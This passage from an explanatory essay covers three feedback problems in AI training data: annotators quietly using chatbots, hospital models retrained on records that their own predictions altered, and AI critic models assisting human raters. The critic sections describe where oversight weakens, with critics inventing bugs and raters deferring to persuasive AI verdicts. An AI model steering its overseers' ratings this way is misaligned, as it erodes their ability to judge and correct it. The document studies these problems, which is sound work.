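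The interviews, the internal documents and Mercor's statement leave little doubt that the practice exists in commercial training and that employers take it seriously, but they do not show how common it is. Journalists look for people with a story to tell, so they are unlikely to interview contractors who never use a chatbot. Cox's source also said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, which could mean 1 per cent or 20. Some of the projects have more than ten thousand contractors, according to one internal document, and no outsider has tested a random sample of their work.

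The effect on models is even less certain, because projects may filter out the assisted ratings, or those ratings may be good. The most alarming possibility raised in the *New Scientist* interviews was model collapse, but Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham thought it unlikely as long as at least a tenth of the data came from people. Milder effects, such as ratings shifting toward a chatbot's preferences, could occur without anything close to a collapse.

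A ban does not guarantee careful human judgement either. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose between a model's answers at random, or deliberately picked the worst, to sabotage the training. The contractor made these ratings without a chatbot's help, but they make the training data worse. A chatbot's ratings would probably have been a more reliable guide to which answer was better.

### Why annotators turn to a chatbot

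The most obvious motive for using a chatbot is that annotators paid by the piece earn more per hour when they work faster. The Mechanical Turk workers received $1 for a summary that Veselovsky and colleagues expected to take about four minutes, or $15 an hour. A worker who could paste in a good summary after one minute would earn four times as much per hour. To deter workers, rules and warnings have to outweigh this gain on every task.

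Many training platforms pay by the hour. Outlier pays hourly for labelling data, writing test prompts and grading a model's output, according to Nieman Lab. Hourly workers earn nothing extra by finishing early, but they may still want to put in less effort. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports rates below the legal minimum wage in several countries, including $7 an hour for a worker in Germany. Pay can be even lower, and is sometimes zero, while people learn a new project's rules. Workers who aren't paid to study long guidelines have a reason to let a chatbot read them.

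Insecure work adds to the pressure. Alice complained that companies hire struggling people for as short a time as possible and end projects without warning. The Pulitzer Center reports that when Mindrift, another training platform, celebrated reaching 10,000 members on its chat server, one worker saw each new arrival as reducing her chance of earning money. When too many people are waiting for too few tasks, a worker can lose the job over a single bad review.

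Fear of such a review can lead conscientious people to use a chatbot. Carol, the third worker in *New Scientist*, first used one to check whether her work followed the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. She then found it easier to run everything through a model. By the time of the interview, she was using one model to write the scenarios her projects required and another to produce the accompanying files.

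Better pay would weaken some of these motives but could strengthen this one. Reviewers on OpenAI's Project Lily, where the guidelines keep changing, earn over $50 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. Someone earning that much has little need to save time but a lot to lose by misreading a rule. Alice thought companies that want good data should offer good contracts, and some researchers in the survey recommended fair pay and meaningful tasks. This is plausible, but none of these accounts compares the same task at different rates of pay.

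### Pasting an answer and checking one's own

Carol describes two kinds of chatbot use that affect a dataset differently. An answer pasted from a chatbot is entirely the model's, but an annotator who decides first and then asks for a second opinion usually keeps part of the original judgement. The adoption share, *w*, is how far annotators move, on average, from their own answer toward the adviser's. It is 0 if they ignore the adviser and 1 if they copy it.

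Very different situations can produce the same average score. Suppose five raters would score a chatbot's reply 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 without advice, and an adviser model would score it 7.

| What the raters do | Scores | Mean | Middle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work alone | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| One rater who would have given a 4 copies the 7 | 3, 4, 4, 5, 7 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| All move a fifth of the way to 7 | 3.8, 4.6, 4.6, 4.6, 5.4 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

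In this invented example, *w* is 0.2 in both assisted cases, and so is the effect on the mean. Like a majority vote, the middle score cancels one rater's copying but not a small shift by all five. A reviewer might also question the copied 7 because it stands out from the other scores, whereas nothing in the last row looks odd.

Rules against chatbot use tend to catch pasted text, which developers can more easily filter out because of its style, the paste record and an implausible finishing time. A rater who changes a 4 to a 5 after asking a chatbot for a second opinion is harder to detect, since any careful rater might have chosen a 5. The prevalence estimates above all concern written answers, so they indicate very little about how often raters consult a chatbot before choosing a score. Even if most raters did, the share of chatbot text in their written justifications would not show it.

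Checking can also improve the work, as it did for the annotators who saw a model's labels only after giving their own. If a chatbot points out a rule the rater forgot, the corrected rating may be closer to what the rater would have given with more time. Checking is risky on questions of taste, because the rater cannot tell a correction from the model's preference.

### Detection and false accusations

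Most of the evidence available for catching chatbot users is weak. Of the 44 researchers who had seen chatbot use, 28 mentioned a writing style that resembled AI and 28 mentioned unusually fast work. Only five had used detection software, and in nine cases workers had told them. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that no one can yet reliably separate assisted from unassisted answers in this kind of data. They still think suspiciously fast answers should be excluded, because such speed indicates little effort whether or not a chatbot was involved.

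A document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers on OpenAI's projects from using GPTZero or any other detector because such tools "are not reliable". Reviewers also may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation. They are supposed to judge the overall pattern, looking for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very quick work. Contractors post examples in chat channels and ask one another whether AI wrote them. One contractor said the answer is usually yes. But unless someone confesses, no one learns whether that answer was right, so reviewers can become more confident even if their accuracy doesn't improve.

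The share of accusations that are false depends on the quality of the check and rises as fewer people break the rule. Suppose a check catches 60 per cent of chatbot users, as GPTZero caught six of the ten ChatGPT summaries in 2023, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. If 300 of 1,000 annotators use a chatbot, the check flags 180 users and 70 innocent people, so 28 per cent of the accused are innocent. If a ban reduces the number of users to 50, the same check flags 30 users and 95 innocent people, so 76 per cent of the accused are innocent.

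The OpenAI document also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because people who know the signs can hide them more easily. Alice's instructions to her chatbot suggest that this worry is justified. But the secrecy also prevents innocent people from answering the charge. A contractor who naturally uses many dashes, or who works fast from long practice, could lose the job without learning why. Mercor says it invests heavily in detecting misuse and acts once it has confirmed that someone used AI, but its spokesperson's statement to Cox doesn't explain how it confirms a case.

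Falsely accusing annotators of using chatbots can harm the data as well as the annotators. A project that discards fluent or tidy answers also loses some of its best human ones, and the remaining answers no longer fairly represent what its annotators think. Velutharambath and colleagues advise researchers to publish their exclusion criteria and run their analysis with and without the suspect answers. A developer could similarly train a model on each version of the dataset to see how much the disputed answers affect it, without having to determine who wrote them.

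The survey paper also suggests permitting some uses and asking annotators to record which tool they used, for what, and how much they relied on it. Such a record would distinguish Carol's early checks from her later habit of generating everything, which no style detector can do. But it depends on honesty, and 20 of the 31 Prolific workers denied what the evidence strongly indicated. They had little reason to be honest if they feared for their pay. Annotators have more reason to be honest if they can admit to getting a second opinion without losing work, though developers would still need another way to judge ratings that have no known right answer.

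Some researchers supervise a small group of annotators in-house or in a laboratory. This can keep them from using chatbots for the task, but each answer costs much more. On Prolific, people who often used ChatGPT in daily life were more likely to use it for the summaries. Supervision would stop them from using it during the task, but it would not remove any influence of their daily use on their answers.

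## Hospital models retrained on records that their predictions have changed

Hospitals produce training data without hiring annotators. Doctors and nurses enter diagnoses, treatments and outcomes in electronic health records, and developers use the records to train models that predict, for example, which intensive-care patients are likely to die. Once staff see a model's predictions, the predictions influence what they do and therefore what they record. Developers still have good reason to retrain on the newer records, because patients and treatments change and a model that isn't updated becomes less accurate.

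Predictions can alter the records in two ways. A clinician may accept a wrong prediction and record it as the diagnosis, or may act on a correct warning and prevent the outcome, which makes the warning look false in the record. Only the first works by changing the clinician's judgement, but the next model learns from both results as ordinary labels.

### Two patients

Suppose a 74-year-old woman arrives at a hospital short of breath because her heart is failing. A diagnostic model suggests pneumonia. Her doctor had suspected heart failure but finds pneumonia plausible and records it. The next model trains on her symptoms and X-ray with the label "pneumonia", which makes it slightly more likely to suggest pneumonia for similar patients. If the hospital checks the old model against its records, it will count the mistake as a correct diagnosis.

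On another ward, a 60-year-old man's pulse has risen overnight and his blood pressure has dropped. An early-warning model correctly flags him as likely to deteriorate. A nurse calls a doctor, who finds an infection and starts antibiotics, and the man goes home five days later. His record shows a rising pulse, falling blood pressure and no deterioration. The warning counts as a false alarm, and the next model learns from his record that patients like him are fairly safe.

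A second doctor could correct the woman's wrong label by looking at her X-ray again. The man's label is already right, since he did not deteriorate, but his record doesn't show what would have happened without the warning because no one observed it. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) explains why this matters when a hospital replaces a risk score that staff already act on. The new score is trained on the outcomes of patients whose care was guided by the old one, so its predictions no longer match patients' actual risk once the old score is gone.

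Medicine had such feedback loops before it had AI. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* points out that studies of diagnosed cases shape doctors' understanding of a disease, which shapes whom they diagnose. For instance, if doctors rarely look for a disease in young people, the studies will include few young patients and seem to confirm that the disease is rare among them.

### Wrong predictions that become labels

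Adam, Chang and colleagues (*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, 2020) simulated the first route using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10 per cent of which ended in death. They trained models on the oldest records to predict who would die, then updated the models year by year up to 2019. Whenever a model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, the simulation could change that patient's label from "survived" to "died".

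The paper's explanation for this change is that doctors who believe a patient is dying may switch from treatment to palliative care, and the patient then dies. The label would be accurate, although the prediction was wrong when the model made it. The calculation is the same as for an accepted misdiagnosis, because in both cases the model's error becomes the label.

When clinicians adopted every prediction (an adoption share of 1), the false positive rate, meaning the share of survivors whom the model predicted would die, grew "uncontrollably" with the number of updates. A rough calculation shows why. Out of 1,000 patients, about 100 die and 900 survive. At the models' initial false positive rate of 20 per cent, the model wrongly predicts that 180 of the survivors will die. If all 180 labels change to death, the records contain 280 death labels, and 64 per cent of them come from the model's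 errors.

The model predicts death for any patient whose risk score exceeds a threshold. After each update, Adam and colleagues reset the threshold to bring the false positive rate back to 20 per cent, but they calculated that rate from records in which the 180 patients no longer counted as survivors. If a hospital retrains only on its latest patients, and the new model reproduces their labels perfectly, the model will flag those 180 and 20 per cent of the other 720 survivors, or 324 in all. Its true false positive rate is then 36 per cent, rising to 49 per cent after another round.

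Training on older, unaffected records slows the rise in the false positive rate. In the simulation, it rose least in models that kept learning from all the data, including the original training set. Retraining on the past year alone was among the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it because it helps models adapt quickly when a hospital changes its record system.

A hospital could miss the problem if it relied on AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. In one simulation this ranking hardly changed, so the AUC stayed stable while the false positive rate kept rising. The harm did show up in the AUC of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Compared with a forest that was never updated, one updated yearly had a higher AUC when the records were unaltered and a lower AUC when they were altered.

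Adam and colleagues also simulated clinicians who adopted between 50 and 90 per cent of the wrong predictions, and the false positive rate rose more slowly. Even at 50 per cent, though, the model would change 90 labels in the example above, and almost half of the 190 recorded deaths would come from its mistakes. The model's initial false positive rate mattered much more than how often clinicians made such errors by themselves.

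In another version, clinicians trusted the model less as its false positive rate on the original training records increased. This protected one type of model but not the random forest. The forest's threshold had risen, so it made fewer false positives on the old records, and the simulated clinicians trusted it more even as it got worse on new patients. Using recent records instead would be no better, because every error that clinicians had accepted would count as a correct prediction.

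Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, which is a fair description, since a hospital would surely investigate if its recorded death rate jumped from 10 to 28 per cent. The error also does not always keep growing. On a simple artificial dataset, the models became less accurate at first but recovered as they received more correct labels.

### Errors that resemble good data

In a second paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues studied how to slow this process. Error amplification occurs when a model's error grows over updates because its mistakes have entered the labels it is retrained on. They warn that a model may end up predicting its own earlier outputs instead of what happens to patients. The researchers used the Boston records again, along with datasets on income and credit risk, and assumed full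 adoption in most simulations.

Among neural networks of different sizes, the largest predicted deaths better than the simplest model once it had enough correct labels. But with a false positive rate of 20 per cent it also deteriorated much faster, because it could memorise the altered labels. Two standard methods of discouraging memorisation reduced the damage substantially. The threshold with the best initial F1 score gave a false positive rate of 19 per cent, but a stricter one that reduced this to 9 per cent led to better predictions in later years.

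Attempts to find the altered labels mostly failed. One method removes a record, retrains the model and checks whether it improves. Another, Data Shapley, estimates a record's value across many combinations of records. A third discards the cases the model was least confident about. All three could find randomly altered labels in the income data better than chance. In the credit data, none of them could find labels that the model's own errors had altered. A model's errors are harder to distinguish from good data because they follow its existing pattern, whereas a random error often contradicts the labels of similar cases.

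Other methods did help. One gives less weight to records that conflict with a small set of reliable labels, but it slows learning when there are no errors to correct. A statistical correction first developed for unreliable survey answers worked well on the hospital data and less well on the income data. The most effective method was also the crudest: discarding the records of all new patients who the old model had predicted would die.

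Detecting a feedback loop is easier than finding the labels it has altered. The first paper proposed checking whether the model suddenly seems to catch a larger share of recorded deaths after staff start using it. In one test, a model trained on only 100 patients had an initial false positive rate of 5 per cent. The check detected the loop after 40 new patients, by which time the rate had reached 25 per cent. With 1,000 training patients, detection took 440 new patients, but the rate was still about 5 per cent. In practice, the share of deaths the model seems to catch could also rise because the model has improved or the patients have changed.

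Hospitals often test a new model in a silent trial, in which it makes predictions that staff do not see. This is a fair test of the model's initial accuracy, but it cannot reveal error amplification, because the hidden predictions cannot change the records.

### Correct warnings that look false

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the second route in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022; later version in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2023), using data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems, in Boston and New York. They varied the effective intervention rate, which is the share of a model's correct warnings that lead staff to prevent the outcome. They divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict deaths, simulated its use in the next and then retrained it. Each time, they set the model's threshold to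 catch 90 per cent of deaths.

The table shows the effect of a single retraining at the lowest rate tested, where 5 per cent of correct warnings prevented a death. Specificity is the share of survivors for whom the model correctly predicts survival. The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well a model predicts deaths without raising too many false alarms.

| Measure | No influence on the records | 5% of correct warnings prevent a death |
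|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Specificity | 44% | 27% |

Specificity fell by 17 percentage points, or 39 per cent of the original figure. For every 900 survivors, false alarms would rise from 504 to 657. Over all the retrainings, average specificity fell less, from 60 to 48 per cent. It fell to 41 per cent when half of the correct warnings prevented a death. Making prevented deaths ten times as frequent increased the average loss only from 12 to 19 points, so they may not be the only cause.

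Another likely cause is the assumption that staff neglect some patients whom the model considers safe. In these simulations, 1 per cent of the patients it correctly expected to survive die instead. Because that group is large, neglect can cause about as many deaths as the warnings prevent. If 10 per cent of patients die, an effective intervention rate of 5 per cent prevents four or five deaths per 1,000 patients, and neglect causes about the same number. The patients who die of neglect had looked low-risk, so a retrained model that must still catch 90 per cent of deaths needs a lower threshold and flags many more people. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining harms a model even with little or no neglect, but the figures in the table include neglect, so they cannot show how much harm the successful warnings did by themselves.

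A model can also affect records that developers later use to train a different model. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that predicts acute kidney injury, which can lead to death. The New York records for training a later mortality model contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them within 72 hours of such an injury. The simulations also included neglect. When 5 per cent of the kidney model's correct warnings worked, 18 of the deaths disappeared from the records, and the mortality model's specificity fell from 63 to 58 per cent. At a rate of 50 per cent, 185 deaths disappeared and specificity fell to 54 per cent. The developers of the mortality model might not know that the hospital had used a kidney model.

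Vaid and colleagues criticise the 2020 study for assuming unrealistic neglect and rigid obedience to wrong predictions. They also argue that the changes they simulated do not affect models that diagnose a patient's present condition, because treatment cannot alter a past diagnosis. That is true of the second route, but on the first route the prediction can change what the doctor writes down, as it did for the woman with heart failure.

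The two routes can also offset each other. Accepted false alarms add deaths or diagnoses to the records, and successful warnings keep others out. If the numbers added and kept out were similar, the hospital's overall rates would look normal, but the next model would overestimate the risk for some patients and underestimate it for others.

### An early-warning system in Toronto

The best evidence from a hospital that uses such a model comes from a conference poster by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. Since October 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. The researchers wanted to know whether they could safely retrain the model on records created after its introduction.

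Researchers surveyed clinicians at the time of 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. When clinicians agreed with an alert, they tended to do more afterwards, such as assessing the patient or ordering tests. The alerts that clinicians agreed with but had not expected are the most likely to have changed what they did.

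The researchers then simulated retraining with effective intervention rates of 10, 30 and 50 per cent. The 10 per cent rate was closest to what they had observed. For CHARTwatch, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2 per cent, though the changes added up over time. Vaid and colleagues had found a loss of almost 10 per cent after one retraining, at half that intervention rate. The studies used different patients and outcomes, and the neglect in Vaid and colleagues' simulation may explain part of the difference.

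The Toronto result suggests that a hospital could retrain such a system once without much harm, but the estimate is rough. Deciding whether an alert prevented a deterioration means judging what would have happened without it. Even if that judgement were always right, 10 successes in 100 alerts would be compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 per cent. The AUC also tends to understate the damage. In Vaid and colleagues' simulation it fell by much less than specificity, and in the 2020 study it sometimes did not fall at all.

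The alerts and the clinicians' reactions to them were real, but the retraining was simulated, and staff never worked with the retrained models. Adam and colleagues also cite an example from outside medicine, Nikhil Malik's 2020 analysis of house-price estimates on the property website Zillow. Malik found that Zillow's model amplified pricing errors, particularly by inflating prices after overestimating them.

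Real cases may be scarce partly because few medical devices change after approval. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration supports "predetermined change control plans", which allow controlled updates to a model, but that retraining after deployment has been reported for few approved AI devices. The researchers also repeatedly retrained models that predict dangerously high blood sugar in young people with diabetes. Using only the latest batch of data made accuracy fluctuate more and increased differences between social groups. The recorded outcomes came from glucose sensors, so there are reasons to keep older data even when clinicians can't record a wrong prediction as the result.

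### Adoption and later correction

The simulations of partial adoption assume that clinicians accept or reject a model's errors at random. Adam and colleagues showed in 2022 that this assumption affects how much the model deteriorates. They compared a model with a false positive rate of 10 per cent, all of whose errors became labels, with a model whose rate was 20 per cent but only half of whose errors did. Both altered about the same number of labels at first, but the second deteriorated much less. When clinicians reject errors at random, some patients similar to the mislabelled ones keep their correct labels, which the next model can learn from.

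Real clinicians do not choose at random which predictions to accept. Ten of those who linked medical terms to a vocabulary accepted the same wrong entry. If doctors reject a model's obvious errors and accept its plausible ones, few of the patients with plausible errors will be labeled correctly. Doctors might then adopt a small share of the model's predictions overall, but the effect on those patients would be close to that of full adoption.

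The simulations also leave out the later correction of wrong diagnoses. If doctors accepted 70 per cent of a model's false suspicions of cancer and biopsies overturned 90 per cent of those diagnoses, only 7 per cent of the false suspicions would remain in the record. With correction on this scale, the first route would do little harm.

However, biopsies remove only some errors from the record. They correct false alarms, but missed cancers usually stay uncorrected, like the adenomas that endoscopists overlook. The reverse was true in the 2020 simulation, where only false alarms could alter a label. For diagnostic models, the greater danger may be that each new version learns to miss the same cases. A second reader, preferably one who has not yet seen the prediction, can catch some of these cases, but would catch fewer if their unaided skill had declined.

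### What it costs to exclude patients

Vaid and colleagues recommend that the software that delivers predictions also record whether clinicians act on them. They note that hospitals without such records would have to stop using their models until they had better software. In Mount Sinai's press release about the published study, *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges hospitals to start tracking affected patients promptly and urges government agencies to issue guidelines.

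A developer could add an input to the next model that records whether anyone acted on a prediction for each patient. In the simulations, models relied too heavily on this input, and retrained models then did worse on new patients. One difficulty is that when a new patient arrives, no one has acted on a prediction yet.

The alternative is to exclude the affected patients. Without a record of which predictions clinicians acted on, a developer may have to exclude everyone the model flagged. For the model in the table, with a specificity of 44 per cent and a death rate of 10 per cent, that means excluding 594 of every 1,000 patients, including 90 of the 100 who died. The remaining 406 patients include only ten deaths, all of which the old model missed. If the hospital knew that clinicians had acted on one alert in ten, it could exclude about 59 patients instead. When Vaid and colleagues excluded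 only as many patients as the intervention rate required, the area under the precision-recall curve mostly recovered but specificity did not.

Colacci and colleagues tested a narrower rule, which excludes patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert might have saved them. They conclude that it may help. But the rule also removes ordinary false alarms, which could help train the next model to give fewer of them. A similar rule for a diagnostic model would exclude records that contradict the model's prediction. It would keep records that agree with the prediction, even when the model may have persuaded the clinician, as with the woman whose doctor accepted the wrong diagnosis.

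Adam and colleagues got their best results by discarding all flagged patients, which avoids this problem but loses far more data. The method's success may also be partly specific to the Boston records, because the 2020 paper notes that it improved the AUC even without a feedback loop. The method would not remove a missed diagnosis that a doctor had accepted, since the model never flagged that patient.

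In 2022, Adam and colleagues suggested asking clinicians for their opinion just before and just after they see a prediction. A hospital would do this only for a random sample of patients, to avoid disrupting work. The two answers show how much the prediction changed the clinician's opinion, and the first is a diagnosis that this prediction has not influenced. The first answer would have preserved the doctor's original suspicion about the woman with heart failure. For the man with the infection, it would only have added the doctor's forecast to the model's, because treatment prevented anyone from learning whether either was right.

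## Raters who compare chatbot answers with the help of an AI critic

OpenAI's projects forbid contractors to consult a chatbot while they rate answers, yet OpenAI's researchers have built AI systems to help raters. Chatbots' answers have become hard to check. A rater may overlook a serious mistake in a long program or a summary of an unfamiliar text, and training then rewards the chatbot for the mistake. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) therefore includes among its aims AI systems that "assist humans at evaluating AI".

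In much of this work, a critic model reads a user's request and the chatbot's answer, then writes a critique, a set of comments that point out flaws in the answer. A rater reads the answer and the comments, decides which comments are right, and scores the answer or compares it with another. Like other preference data, these ratings train a reward model, which is used to train the next chatbot.

A critique gives the rater something to check. If the critique is that a program fails when a list is empty, the rater can run it with an empty list. Critiques could therefore cause less anchoring than the suggested tags in the vaccine experiment, which came without reasons. But many comments take much longer to verify, and a rater may also assume that an answer without comments is sound.

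The critic and the chatbot are often versions of the same model. If the next chatbot also provides the next critic, the circle closes.

### Planted flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise these summaries. They asked people to write as many different criticisms of a summary as they could and to rate it from 1 to 7. Half of the participants worked alone. The others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit.

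The summaries came from the model, from people who did the task honestly, and from the same people when they deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect. The people who planted the flaws later checked whether participants had found them and judged whether the participants' other criticisms were valid.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
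| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model's summaries that participants criticised | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The planted flaws are the best evidence that critiques help, because the researchers knew these flaws existed. The lower ratings are harder to interpret. Participants found more serious flaws with the model's help, but the biggest increase was in minor ones. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.4 per misleading summary.

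Participants also reported more flaws when they saw more critiques. In an earlier test, they reported an average of 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight. A developer who shows raters more critiques will therefore probably get lower scores for the same answers.

A uniform drop in scores would do little harm, because a reward model needs to learn which answers are better than others. Saunders and colleagues had first tested critiques on this kind of comparison, asking raters to compare summaries and treating the combined judgement of five unaided people as the right answer. Critiques written by people made individual raters significantly more accurate, but the model's critiques produced only a small improvement that could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling.

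The result is weak evidence against critiques, because the five people whose judgments set the standard worked without them. If a critique revealed a flaw that all five had missed, a rater who took it into account would have counted as wrong. Still, the study's well-known gains were in finding flaws, and the task closest to collecting preference data showed no clear gain.

### Real and invented bugs in code

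Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) presented CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4 that comments on computer code. To obtain code with known mistakes, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI also gave them a critic model and asked them to choose bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered program. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train CriticGPT.

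Critics trained only on code without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for. Critics learn from the same human judgement whose weaknesses they are meant to make up for, and their training worked best when people already knew of a bug the critic should find.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, even though these contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. When contractors compared critiques of this code without knowing who wrote them, they preferred the models' critiques to people's more than 80 per cent of the time. For bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, the paper reports a preference of 63 per cent. Its abstract describes this as a preference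 over people's critiques, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes it as one for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's.

Critics also report bugs that don't exist. The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include both a real bug and an invented one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by generating several critiques of each program and selecting the one with the highest value of

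reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but contain more false alarms and trivial complaints. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best chatbot. To find out, they would have had to collect ratings and train a chatbot for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

People can remove some of the AI critic's false alarms. In one test, contractors received a form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, delete, edit or add to. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and more thorough than those of people working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone. According to OpenAI, a second contractor preferred the joint critique to an unaided person's more than 60 per cent of the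 time.

The contractors often kept or deleted the critic's comments but seldom added new ones, so they mainly filtered its output. Filtering is useful, but it doesn't catch bugs the critic missed. The clinicians who worked with suggested medical terms marked fewer of the terms their software had overlooked, and the contractors may likewise have searched less for bugs the critic hadn't flagged.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly non-code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 per cent of cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6 per cent of the time.

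The critic clearly helped people find problems that the first contractor had not reported. But the fourfold difference exaggerates how much it improved contractors' ability to spot problems, because the critic had also selected the answers that looked most suspicious. Some contractors may have believed false complaints, since OpenAI acknowledges that raters sometimes mislabel answers after reading about an invented problem.

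### Which kinds of help lead to over-reliance

A critique is only one way to present an AI's judgement. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could negate the benefit of having a human rater. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested which kinds of help lead raters to defer in this way.

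Their raters judged whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were factually accurate. An AI system did the same task by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. The researchers ran the system 50 times on each sentence. They used the most common verdict as the AI's rating and the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. They compared all ratings with labels from more careful human raters.

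They first tested "hybridisation", in which people and the AI each rate the sentences they are better at. They used the AI's rating when its confidence was above 62 per cent, and people rated the rest.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One unaided person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several unaided people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people on its low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
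| AI, with people who saw its evidence on those sentences | 91.3% |

Only 280 sentences went to people. The AI judged 60.5 per cent of these correctly, while the majority answer of unaided people was correct for 71.3 per cent. Dividing the work was more accurate than leaving it all to the AI because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure.

The method does not correct the AI's confident mistakes. The figures imply that the AI misjudged about 236 sentences, of which about 125 were among the 1,638 that no person rated. A developer who trained a model on the combined labels would train it on all of these errors. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

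The next experiment tested ways to help people with the sentences the AI was unsure about. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, worked over the same period. One group had no help, and each of the other nine saw a different selection of the AI's output. The table shows how six of these selections affected accuracy compared with no help.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
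|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate | No clear effect |
| Verdict | More accurate | No clear effect |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Opposing arguments for two verdicts | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The fullest explanations, which gave the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, helped raters most when the AI was right. In those cases, raters who saw them answered correctly 86 per cent of the time. But when the AI was wrong, the explanations reduced accuracy by about as much as they had raised it, so overall accuracy did not clearly improve. The AI's confidence score didn't prevent this, although the score was fairly reliable and the display warned raters that the verdict could be mistaken.

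Only search results with quoted evidence significantly improved accuracy overall, from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent on the 280 sentences. With this display, raters didn't have to find sources but still drew their own conclusions. The opposing arguments caused no over-reliance either, but Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored them because there was so much text.

The 4-point improvement is more trustworthy than the rise from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent in the final step of the earlier table. That step compares unaided people with people who rated later and had more practice, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the rise.

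In a third round, raters from the same pool judged 82.7 per cent of the sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1 per cent in the first round. Quoted evidence no longer made them more accurate, and the display with reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help. A developer who tests an assistant once and then keeps using it could therefore make labels worse once raters are more accurate on their own. The experiment doesn't show why unaided accuracy rose. Many raters may have learned from the task itself, but some had also worked with the assistant, and weaker raters may have dropped out.

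Showing raters evidence works better when evidence can settle the question. For judgements of tone, an assistant can offer little besides its own reasoning and verdict, which misled raters here. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences, but this is true only of ratings that the assistant hasn't swayed.

### AI assistance in current training and code review

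In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a large project in which annotators produced preference data with AI help. Before an annotator compared two answers, a language model drafted a description of what a good answer should contain and a guideline for that comparison. Annotators checked and edited these drafts. They could also consult search engines and the most capable chatbots, but could not leave the judgement entirely to these tools. The paper still classifies the results as "human annotation".

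These labels affected far more data than the annotators saw. The developers gave the labels as examples to several language models, had the models label further comparisons, and then trained a reward model on the models' labels. They also used the annotators' labels to choose the best version of the reward model and to find the kinds of comparison it got wrong. After eight rounds and about a million comparisons, they selected the rest of the data automatically, for a final set of 26 million comparisons.

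The largest of the resulting reward models outperformed earlier open models on seven standard tests, so annotators can use AI help and still produce data that trains a strong reward model. It is unclear from the scores whether the model also learned the preferences of the chatbots that the annotators consulted. The project did not close the feedback loop, because the new reward model helped decide which comparisons to label next but did not advise the annotators.

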